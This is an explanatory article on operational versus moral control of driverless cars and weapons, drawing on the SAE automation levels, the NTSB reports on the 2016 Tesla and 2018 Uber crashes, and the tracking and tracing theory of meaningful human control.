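# Operational control and moral control of highly and fully automated machines

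## What are operational control and moral control?

Highly and fully automated machines, such as driverless taxis and some weapons, do a whole task without a person operating them. These machines can injure people, so philosophers, engineers and lawyers have asked what human control, if any, remains when nobody steers, brakes or stands ready to do so. "Control" has two senses here. Operational control is directly producing a machine's movements from moment to moment, for example by steering and braking, and either a person or software can have it. Moral control is control that makes a machine's conduct respond to human moral reasons and allows other people to fairly hold someone accountable for that conduct. A driverless taxi is designed so that no person has operational control. Writers disagree about whether anyone can still have moral control.

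Suppose a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals is taking one passenger across a city. On a two-lane road with a solid centre line, which drivers may not ordinarily cross, it comes up behind a cyclist riding at 12 kilometres an hour. The oncoming lane is empty. A human driver might wait, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the line to give the cyclist more room, breaking a rule partly for the cyclist's sake and partly to save time. The taxi slows and stays behind. The passenger is late, cars are queuing, and the cyclist can hear them. Who is in control of the taxi?

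Suppose an automated taxi is behind a cyclist. The passenger chose the destination, and software turns the wheels. Engineers wrote that software months ago, a company put the taxi on this road, and a legislature made the rule about the line marked on it. All of them have some influence on what the taxi does, but none of them is driving it.

### Three levels of driving

In 1985, the psychologist John Michon proposed that driving consists of tasks at three levels. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses these levels as its starting point for discussing automated cars. Strategic tasks concern the plan of the journey, such as choosing to go to the station. Tactical tasks are manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking a cyclist. Operational tasks are the small physical acts that carry out a manoeuvre, such as turning the wheel a few degrees to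 the left. Each level constrains the one below it. For example, a driver going to the station has a reason to overtake on this road, and a driver overtaking has a reason to steer left.

The levels differ in speed as well as scope. FAME's *Operational driving task* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, describes operational work as split-second reaction, such as micro-corrections to steering and braking to hold a lane or avoid a sudden obstacle. The companion entry, FAME's *Tactical driving task* (2024), describes tactical work as controlling manoeuvres in response to the circumstances directly ahead, which either a driver or an automated system may do.

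By this scheme, the passenger in the taxi has only strategic control. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same example. A passenger who tells an automated car to drive to a certain place has strategic control, because the command sets the plan but doesn't specify the car's individual movements. In the paper, operational control means physical influence on the vehicle's motion, such as a driver has when turning a steering wheel, which moves a shaft and a rack that turn the road wheels.

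A passenger in a driverless taxi has lost very little control. People who take a train, a bus or an ordinary taxi also choose a destination without deciding when to brake, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out. But in an ordinary taxi, a driver does the tactical and operational work, and that driver can be blamed, thanked, questioned by the police or asked to keep back from a cyclist. In a driverless taxi, software does this work instead of a person.

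Michon's scheme describes this well enough, but it is a poor test of whether people have the kind of control that matters morally. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrase it as the definition that a vehicle is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to that agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. On this definition, the passenger controls the taxi merely because it is heading for the right station. They think such loose control makes accidents more likely, since a person's general plan then takes effect through processes that the person neither understands nor directs. They also object that the definition applies equally to people and software, whereas only people can bear responsibility for what goes wrong.

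### Levels of automation

Engineers and regulators usually describe how driving is divided between person and system with a scale from SAE International, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. The newest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task". According to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, this task includes the real-time operational and tactical work of driving but not the strategic part. A system that performs the entire dynamic driving task therefore does everything in Michon's scheme except choose where to go.

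The four levels that matter here differ in who drives, who watches the road, and who is the fallback, meaning whoever must bring the vehicle to safety when something fails.

| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where the system drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system, with a driver who corrects it | The driver | The driver | Where the feature works and the driver supervises |
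| 3 | The system | The system | A person, after an alert or an evident fault | Under stated conditions |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system | Under stated conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | The system | Wherever and whenever a human could drive |

The big change comes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the person in the driver's seat counts as driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, because they must supervise constantly. At level 3 the person may attend to something else but must take over on request, with at least a few seconds to prepare, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. At level 4 the person no longer has to take over. SAE's 2021 edition gives the example of a catastrophic event, such as a complete loss of power, after which the system itself brings the vehicle into a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stop that is as safe as the situation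 allows.

The "stated conditions" of levels 3 and 4 make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the designers intended the system to work. The taxi behind the cyclist might have a domain of mapped streets in one city, in any weather short of snow. It is a level 4 vehicle because it needs no human action inside that domain and should not drive outside it. The driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo are also at level 4, and no system had reached level 5 at the beginning of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*. Full automation is still hypothetical, so philosophers have to base their conclusions about it on level 4.

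Older editions of the SAE standard called level 4 "high driving automation" and level 5 "full driving automation". In September 2026 SAE replaced these names with short descriptions. Level 4 is now described as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The older names are shorter and remain useful.

Two features of the SAE standard limit what it can contribute to a question about morality. First, it assigns roles by design, regardless of how people perform. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running is still the driver. The levels therefore describe what designers expect of people, which may be more than people can do. Second, the 2021 edition, which cites Michon's paper, lists "control" among the terms that engineers should no longer use. One of its guiding principles is to avoid ambiguous terms.

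### When operation is impossible by design

Saying that a machine's design rules out human operation can mean that the machine has no controls, that there is no time to use them, or that nobody has the job of using them. These conditions often occur together, but one can occur without the others.

The taxi has no controls, so a passenger who saw a collision coming could not steer or brake. Other level 4 vehicles may have controls. SAE (2022), in a chart for the general public, gives the local driverless taxi as its example of level 4 and adds that such a vehicle may or may not have pedals and a steering wheel. Under the Chinese standards that City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* described in August 2026, a driver has the option to intervene at level 4. Even a level 5 vehicle can have a steering wheel. In SAE's list of user roles, which Simmons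 Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, a passenger at that level can ask the system to disengage and then become the driver.

Lack of time can also prevent a person from exercising operational control, even if they have a wheel, pedals and an explicit duty to use them. Calvert and colleagues discuss truck platoons, in which radio links let several trucks follow one another at very short distances. The systems in use are at levels 1 and 2, so every driver must keep watching and be ready to act. Yet while the platoon is running, the drivers of the following trucks have little or no operational control, and Calvert and colleagues doubt how far these drivers could meaningfully take it back. Distance can also leave too little time to act. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that would respond to a steering command from Earth after about 14 minutes, too late to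 avoid a crater that has just come into view.

Another case is a level 4 car with a steering wheel and a sleeping owner. The controls work, and on a quiet road there may be plenty of time to use them, but the owner is a passenger and has no duty to watch. "Impossible" is a strong word for this case, because a passenger who happened to be awake could perhaps take the wheel, and the manufacturer could make the owner a supervisor by rewriting the manual. Giving the taxi a wheel would mean rebuilding it. Where the obstacle is human reaction time, neither a new manual nor new controls would help, and the only remedy would be to slow the machine down.

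So the SAE level does not settle whether a person can operate a given machine. A person can operate some level 4 vehicles, while some level 2 trucks make this almost impossible. The driverless taxi is a clearer case because it has no controls and no person with the task of driving. The company that operates it may well employ remote assistants, who give information or advice to a vehicle that goes on driving itself. AVSC (2026), a consortium of vehicle companies and other firms in the field, published guidance on training them. If the company instead employed remote drivers, who steered and braked from a distance, a person would have operational control.

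### Moral control

A machine is under moral control when its conduct is responsive to human moral reasons and a person is fairly answerable for that conduct.

To be responsive, the taxi would have to behave differently when the reasons were different. Staying behind the cyclist is considerate if the taxi does so because passing would be dangerous. But if it would also have stayed behind with the cyclist waving it past, or with an ambulance stuck in the queue, then its good conduct has little to do with the reasons that made the conduct good. The reasons have to be human ones, such as the cyclist's interest in staying alive, the passenger's wish to arrive, or the public's interest in having people obey the rules of the road.

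A person is answerable when others may reasonably ask them for an explanation, and may blame them if the explanation is bad. The requirement that a person be fairly answerable excludes scapegoats. A company's terms of service could make passengers accept responsibility for every collision. The passenger in the vehicle behind the cyclist would then be answerable under those terms, but it would be unfair to blame someone who could neither foresee nor prevent the collision.

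Neither part is enough without the other. If an engineer knowingly releases software that cannot detect bicycles, somebody is to blame for what follows, but the taxi still does not respond to the most important reason on the road. If the software handles cyclists correctly, but so many people have worked on it that nobody understands it or regards its behaviour as their own concern, there may be nobody who can fairly answer for the taxi when it one day fails.

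Control of this kind is commonly called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use it, as does *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), which summarises four years' work by philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology. The Delft theory has a condition for each of the two parts, "tracking" for responsiveness and "tracing" for answerability. The Delft researchers do not use the term "moral control", but this wider term is also useful because a critic may reject their theory and still want to know whether anyone is in moral control of the taxi.

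The distinction between operational and moral control is easy to confuse with the one between direct and indirect control. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compared American policy on weapons and on vehicles and found these two types of human control, direct and indirect, in it. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance. After years of testing, the taxi's makers could have a great deal of indirect control without having moral control. A system can reliably carry out a policy that gives the cyclist's safety too little weight, and a record of good performance does not identify anyone who will answer for failures.

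Without moral control, there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, he argued that blame requires some ability to predict and control what happens, and that people may lack this ability when a machine learns.

### The question

The loss of operational control entails the loss of moral control only if no arrangement of engineers, companies, assistants and laws could put anyone in moral control of a machine that no person operates. If even one such arrangement is possible, the entailment fails, though it is still an open question whether any company that runs driverless taxis has achieved one.

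One reason to answer yes is that people ordinarily blame a driver who hits a cyclist because the driver could have braked, and they withdraw the blame if they learn that the brakes had failed through no fault of the driver's. Older law treats control similarly. Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define control by whether one operator can steer the vehicle directly. If that definition is right, the taxi is under no human control, and it is hard to see what a specifically moral kind of control could add.

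The Delft group answers that direct steering is only one form of control. In their view, a relationship between people and a machine can preserve human responsibility "even in the absence of any specific form of operational control" by an operator. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that this requires revising the concept of control. They present the revision as a way out of a dilemma that Matthias posed, in which society must give up either intelligent machines or human responsibility for what they do. A sceptic can reply that redefining control does not give anyone more of it, so the revision is justified only if it identifies something that people can actually do about the taxi and the cyclist, and can fairly be held to account for.

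Even if moral control required operational control, a person who has operational control of a car, through a steering wheel for example, would not necessarily have moral control of it.

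## Does a person at the controls have moral control?

In a partly automated car, a person sits at working controls while software steers and brakes. The software has operational control most of the time, but the person can take it at any moment. Moral control requires that the car respond to the reasons that matter, such as the life of someone in the road, and that the person can fairly answer for what the car did. Two fatal crashes, in Florida in 2016 and in Arizona in 2018, show how a person can be able to take over and still lack moral control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, investigated both.

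### The Tesla crash in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling along a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot on. Autopilot kept a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and steered within the lane. This made the car a level 2 vehicle, so the driver had to supervise it constantly. A truck coming the other way turned left across the highway. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and went underneath it. The impact tore off the roof, and the driver died.

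According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data contain no sign that the automation ever identified the truck. The car did not slow down, sound a collision warning or apply its emergency brakes. Nothing had broken, but Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing the car's path, which was normal at the time. Federal regulators asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none said that theirs was designed for such collisions in cars up to the 2016 model year.

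Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to give the road their full attention. The highway was straight, the weather was clear, and the NTSB calculated that the Tesla driver and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and respond. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. His last action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit.

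Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It checked whether he was engaged only by measuring the slight turning force of his hands on the wheel, and above 45 mph it waited between one and five minutes before showing a first warning. He received seven of these warnings. Six led to a chime, but none led to the second, louder chime.

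The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Having his hands off the wheel does not prove that the Tesla driver had stopped watching the road. The NTSB found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer, but the phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. Still, a driver who was looking ahead would probably have reacted to a truck across his lane.

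The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance, because it let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. For example, according to the manual, the steering feature was for roads with entry and exit ramps. The highway near Williston had none, but the software would have let him use the feature there at up to 90 mph. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel. It also made the steering feature shut off if the driver needed alerts on three separate occasions, and stay off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

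### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any pedestrian crossing. On routes that Uber had mapped, the system did all the driving. An Uber employee in the driver's seat, the "operator", had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed three weeks of training and had travelled this route 73 times with the automation on.

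The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline of the last few seconds before the crash, based on data the system recorded.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
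| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, still outside the Volvo's path |
| 1.5 | The system classified her as "other", partly in the Volvo's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system classified her as a bicycle in the Volvo's path, with a collision imminent, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
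| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough to respond, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new, stationary object. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people who cross outside a pedestrian crossing.

Uber was also worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, so it programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking. During that second the operator was supposed to notice the danger and act, but the system gave her no alert. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was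 driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. In 17 of 20 variations the car missed the pedestrian, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, towards where she had put her phone. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed system information, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. While the vehicle was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone.

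The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had done little to counter this. It rarely reviewed the video it recorded of its operators, and it had stopped sending a second operator in each vehicle. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

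### Watching and taking over

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* that it expects too much of drivers to assume that both people could have prevented these crashes and simply didn't. They review psychological research on people whose only task is to monitor an automated car. With too little to do, these drivers become less aware of what is happening around them, are more easily distracted and react more slowly. If the car suddenly asks them to take over in an emergency, they often cannot do so quickly and correctly. Calvert and colleagues say that this results from the way human attention works, so it is not purely a matter of choice.

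An earlier event on the Arizona trip shows the difference between taking over and staying alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later, so she was able to drive when prompted. In the collision itself, the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so she would have had to notice Herzberg without help. A person may be able to brake once they have seen a danger and yet be poor at watching for dangers that rarely appear.

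This does not excuse the operator, who chose to play a television show on her phone. The research does not imply that she could not have left the phone in her bag, but it does imply that a company should expect some inattention even from conscientious operators and should not rely on their attention as the only protection for people in the road.

Drivers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) estimated how many skills, rules and pieces of knowledge a newly licensed European driver would still need at each level of automation while the automation was on. They took the skills from a standard for driving tests, the rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic, and the knowledge for unfamiliar situations from advanced driving courses.

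| What the driver needs | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, such as merging into traffic | 128 | 114 | 43 to 114 |
| Rules, such as who has priority | 254 | 250 | 66 to 250 |
| Knowledge for unfamiliar situations, such as handling a skid | 65 | 81 | 34 to 81 |

At level 2 the driver needs slightly fewer skills than in an ordinary car but more knowledge, because supervising the system is a new task. The figures for level 3 are ranges because they depend on the operational design domain. A system that works only in traffic jams leaves the driver with as much to do as at level 2, whereas one that works on most roads requires as few as 43 of the 128 skills. But the level 3 driver is still the fallback and may need all 128 in an emergency. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that drivers cannot do everything the system requires of them, especially at level 3. At level 4 this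 particular mismatch should disappear, since nobody expects the person inside to take over.

These numbers are less precise than they look. Heikoop and colleagues give every item the same weight, so checking the oil counts for as much as steering. They relied partly on inference where they found no literature, and they did not test the framework on drivers. The count makes it plausible that level 3 drivers will be out of practice, but it does not measure how badly they would perform.

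### The gap in control

Calvert and colleagues use these findings about attention to analyse the Florida and Arizona crashes and a third in California in May 2018, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. They first conclude that the software had operational control and could either keep it or pass it to the driver. On this analysis there is no gap, because the driver counts as next in line for control whether or not they are ready to drive.

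Calvert and colleagues then ask whether the vehicle and driver together were under meaningful human control. They judge that all three vehicles failed the tracking condition (responsiveness to human reasons), since none braked or swerved in time despite an overwhelming reason to do so. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. The drivers should have known that others might hold them responsible, but they probably did not understand how poorly they would monitor the car. The manufacturers understood that the car needed a watchful driver, but they used disclaimers to protect themselves from responsibility if the driver failed. Nobody therefore met the whole condition, which Calvert and colleagues call a gap in control and think affects partly automated cars in general.

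A crash alone does not prove that a vehicle was unresponsive to human reasons, and Calvert and colleagues accept that an accident need not mean a loss of control. The Arizona case is convincing because the NTSB later showed that the failure came from the design, which could have failed in the same way with other people crossing mid-block. The California case adds little, since Calvert and colleagues did not know what the driver was doing or why the car failed to stop. Their claim about manufacturers is partly speculative, because a company can disclaim legal liability while its engineers privately accept responsibility for the car's behaviour.

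The main conclusion holds despite these doubts. Calvert and colleagues point out that assigning someone the task of taking over does not make them able to do it.

### The moral crumple zone

If a company can make someone responsible just by putting them in the driver's seat, that person may take the blame for other people's decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a similar position, where people are technically "in-the-loop", or legally liable, but can't steer the system effectively.

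The Uber operator fits this description only in part. She could have watched the road, and Herzberg might have lived if she had, so it is fair to ask her to answer for that. But she did not decide that the system would discard its record of a pedestrian's movements, that it would delay hard braking for a second without alerting her, or that she would work alone. Also blaming her for these things would make her a moral crumple zone. The same applies to the Tesla driver, who ignored the manual but did not choose how long the car would let him do so.

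The NTSB's findings help somewhat in dividing responsibility, although the agency does not determine fault and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits over the accidents. In the Arizona case, it listed Uber's poor safety culture, the state's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. The operator is still partly responsible, since several people can share responsibility for a death. A moral crumple zone exists only where one of them carries more of the blame than their control over events justifies.

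Misplaced blame can also make machines more dangerous. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who cite Elish, warn that gaps in responsibility may leave the people involved without enough ability or motivation to prevent harm. If a company expects the operator to take the blame for a crash, it has less reason to spend money on a second operator or a better alert.

### The case for keeping a driver

A person at the controls can still prevent crashes. In both cases, the NTSB thought an attentive person would have had time to act. Uber's records include an incident in which an oncoming vehicle entered the test vehicle's lane. The operator took over and steered away, hitting a parked car but avoiding what could have been a much worse collision. Investigations of fatal crashes also give a biased picture of human supervision, because when a driver brakes in time there is usually no crash to investigate.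 The three crashes that Calvert and colleagues chose therefore show that supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

For this reason, some researchers would give drivers more to do instead of removing them. Calvert and colleagues report a proposal that drivers should never stop performing operational tasks, since monitoring alone will not keep them engaged. Others would skip the levels of automation that demand an immediate response from the driver. Heikoop and colleagues suggest automating the tasks that people do badly, such as parallel parking, before the ones they do well. They admit that the tasks that are hard for people also tend to be hard for engineers to automate.

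Better supervision is possible too. After the Arizona crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test vehicles, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB thought these changes reduced the risk or began to correct the company's failings. They would have given the operator a much better chance of protecting Herzberg, but Uber's managers and engineers, not the operator, had the power to make them. How well a person at the controls can protect someone in the road depends heavily on managers and engineers who are not in the vehicle.

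The ability to operate a machine is therefore not sufficient for moral control of it. Someone who thinks that moral control requires operation can accept this and reply that both crashes happened because nobody was really driving, so the remedy is to make sure that somebody always is. Heikoop and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite for the higher levels of automation, where they think that designers or control room operators are better candidates for moral responsibility than drivers. The two crashes cannot settle this disagreement, because each vehicle had someone in the driver's seat who could have braked.

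## How could anyone control a machine without operating it?

The most developed argument that people can control machines they do not operate starts from how people control their own actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control a person must have over an action to be responsible for it. Twenty years later, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended their answer to weapons and cars, and this is where the tracking and tracing conditions come from. The argument has four steps:

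1. To be responsible for an action, a person must guide it, but they need not have the power to make something else happen instead.
2. A person guides an action when it comes from a mechanism of decision that responds to reasons and is the person's own.
3. Such a mechanism can extend beyond one person's head and include machines and other people.
4. A machine that nobody operates can therefore be under the kind of human control that responsibility requires, if it responds to human moral reasons and somebody can own what it does.

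Fischer and Ravizza argued for steps 1 and 2. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added step 3, the hardest to defend.

### Guiding an action without power over the outcome

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish guidance control from regulative control. Regulative control is the power to bring about a different outcome from the one that occurs. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it, such as deliberation or habit, is her own and responds to reasons. A driver who turns right on an open road usually has both, since she guides the car to the right and could have taken it left.

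Their example of a learner's car with dual controls shows the difference between the two. The learner decides to turn right and does so, while the instructor does nothing. If she had started to turn left, he would have taken over and made the car go right. The car will turn right whatever she decides, so she has no regulative control over its direction, but she still guides it. If she turns without looking and knocks over a cyclist, she can hardly excuse herself by mentioning what the instructor would have done. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, describes such a person as controlling her behaviour without having control over it.

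The distinction belongs to the debate on free will. If every event has causes that reach back to before anyone was born, perhaps nobody could ever have acted differently. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if that is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Fischer and Ravizza among the compatibilists who see no connection between responsible agency and the freedom to do otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a theory of this type because it doesn't commit them to the conclusion that handing a decision to a machine removes responsibility for it altogether. That conclusion might follow from a rival view, on which responsibility comes from a special human power to escape ordinary causes.

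The example of the learner's car answers the objection that nobody is in control of what they cannot change, but it doesn't show that a person can guide a vehicle without driving it. The learner has her hands on the wheel, so she has operational control and lacks only the power to change the outcome. An engineer who wrote a driverless taxi's software is in almost the opposite position. She isn't steering the taxi, but she had some power over what it does now because she could have written the software differently. To show that someone like her can guide the taxi, the argument must also explain what guiding consists of.

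### Responding to reasons and owning the response

According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person's mechanism of decision must be "moderately" responsive to reasons, meaning that it must allow the person to recognise reasons and act on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic man whose mechanism lets him recognise a reason but not act on it. He sees that someone in the street needs help and agrees that he ought to go out. There is no serious risk, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult. Powerful drugs and some brain injuries can excuse people in the same way.

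Fischer and Ravizza use the word "moderately" because they require much more recognition of reasons than action on them. The person must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but it is enough that they would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation. A man who stays in bed when he should be at work is still responsible if he would get up for a fire, because this shows that he can get up for a reason. This inference is reasonable for people, who can usually act on other reasons if they can act on one, but it is a bad inference for software, because a taxi that would stop for a fire engine may be unable to stop for a bicycle.

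Even for people, being generally responsive to reasons may not be enough for responsibility. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, consider someone who acts against a reason he could not have recognised. It seems wrong to hold him responsible, yet he may recognise enough other reasons to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition. The Uber vehicle in Arizona raises the same problem, because its software responded to many things on the road but not to Elaine Herzberg's presence as a reason to stop.

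Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which means they must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and must base both beliefs on their evidence in an appropriate way. This condition excludes people who have been brainwashed, even though they may respond to reasons very well, because their responses result from what others did to them.

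Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate ownership with a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Because the person knowingly relied on a random procedure, they must answer for the result and cannot blame the coin. The coin is outside the person's mind and responds to no reasons, so a person can evidently be answerable for what an external device settles, even if the device has no judgement. But the person did not control which side came up, so being answerable for a device does not amount to controlling it.

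### From one mind to a system

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with mechanisms inside one person. To go beyond the individual, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to philosophers who think that the mind can extend into the body and the surroundings. The best-known example, from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is a man with a failing memory who records information in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his mind.

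Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose treating autonomous systems as part of the decision mechanisms through which people act. The mechanism behind a driverless taxi's behavior would then include the engineers, the managers who put it on the road, its sensors and software, and perhaps the road itself. For this larger system, they replace guidance control's requirement of responsiveness to reasons with a condition called tracking, and its requirement of ownership with one called tracing.

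They present these as necessary conditions, so a machine that fails either one is not under meaningful human control. Step 4 of the argument needs the stronger claim that a machine that meets both is under control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio come closer to saying this. They write that meeting both conditions gives designers, regulators and others a more meaningful kind of control, and they prefer to treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

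### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and would change if those reasons changed. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording, it must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Because of the words "demonstrably and verifiably", a taxi that responded perfectly would still fail if its makers had no way to show that it did.

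The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Rafael Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same players. Later the match resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires more than a true belief. Two conditionals must also hold:

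- If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

For a taxi, the claim might be that there is a cyclist ahead. If there were no cyclist, the software should not register one, and if there were a cyclist, it should. A taxi that brakes for shadows fails the first test, and one that misses cyclists at dusk fails the second. Engineers may have to accept more errors of one kind to reduce the other, as Uber did when it delayed hard braking because it was worried about false alarms.

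The conditionals have to cover what would happen, not only what has happened. In elementary logic, "if there is a cyclist, the taxi slows down" counts as true whenever there is no cyclist, so a taxi that can't detect bicycles would pass this test until it met one. Nozick's conditionals concern what the taxi would do if a cyclist appeared, even if none ever does. They don't require perfection, so a system with probabilistic outputs can still satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

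Their clearest illustration is a program that tells wolves from huskies. It classifies new photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolves it learned from were standing in snow and the huskies were not. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf. The example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who trained the classifier badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. The program is right as long as the wolves are in snow and the huskies are not, so a long record of correct answers would not reveal the fault unless somebody tested it on a husky in snow.

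A system must track the facts, and it must also track the reasons of the people it acts for. A weapon has to detect whether children are near its target, and it has to behave differently if its commanders' reasons change. A system may track the facts but fail to track the reasons. For example, an automated taxi could detect every cyclist accurately and still pass them too closely, leaving only ten centimetres.

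Tracking also depends on what people know about the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 percent more fuel than there is. A crew who know about the error can read the gauge correctly, but it will mislead a new crew who haven't been told. The machine does not need general moral understanding. The taxi does not have to understand why a cyclist's life matters, as long as it behaves as the people who do understand this have reason to want.

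### Tracing

Under the tracing condition, a system's behaviour must trace back to at least one person who designed, programmed, deployed or operated it and who meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects because of their role.

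The model case is a drunk driver. When she crashes, she may be too drunk to meet the ordinary conditions of responsibility, since she can't judge distances or control her hands properly. But while she was still sober, she chose to drink, knowing she was going to drive, and her responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

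Tracing connects the drunk driver to the same person's earlier decisions, but with a machine it has to lead from what the machine does now to what other people decided earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the pilot of an aircraft with a collision avoidance system, which steers the aircraft away from others in split-second emergencies. The pilot should check beforehand, or have somebody check for her, that the system will allow her to do what she ought to do. If she neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, her responsibility traces back to the missed check. But she must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed through no fault of hers, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

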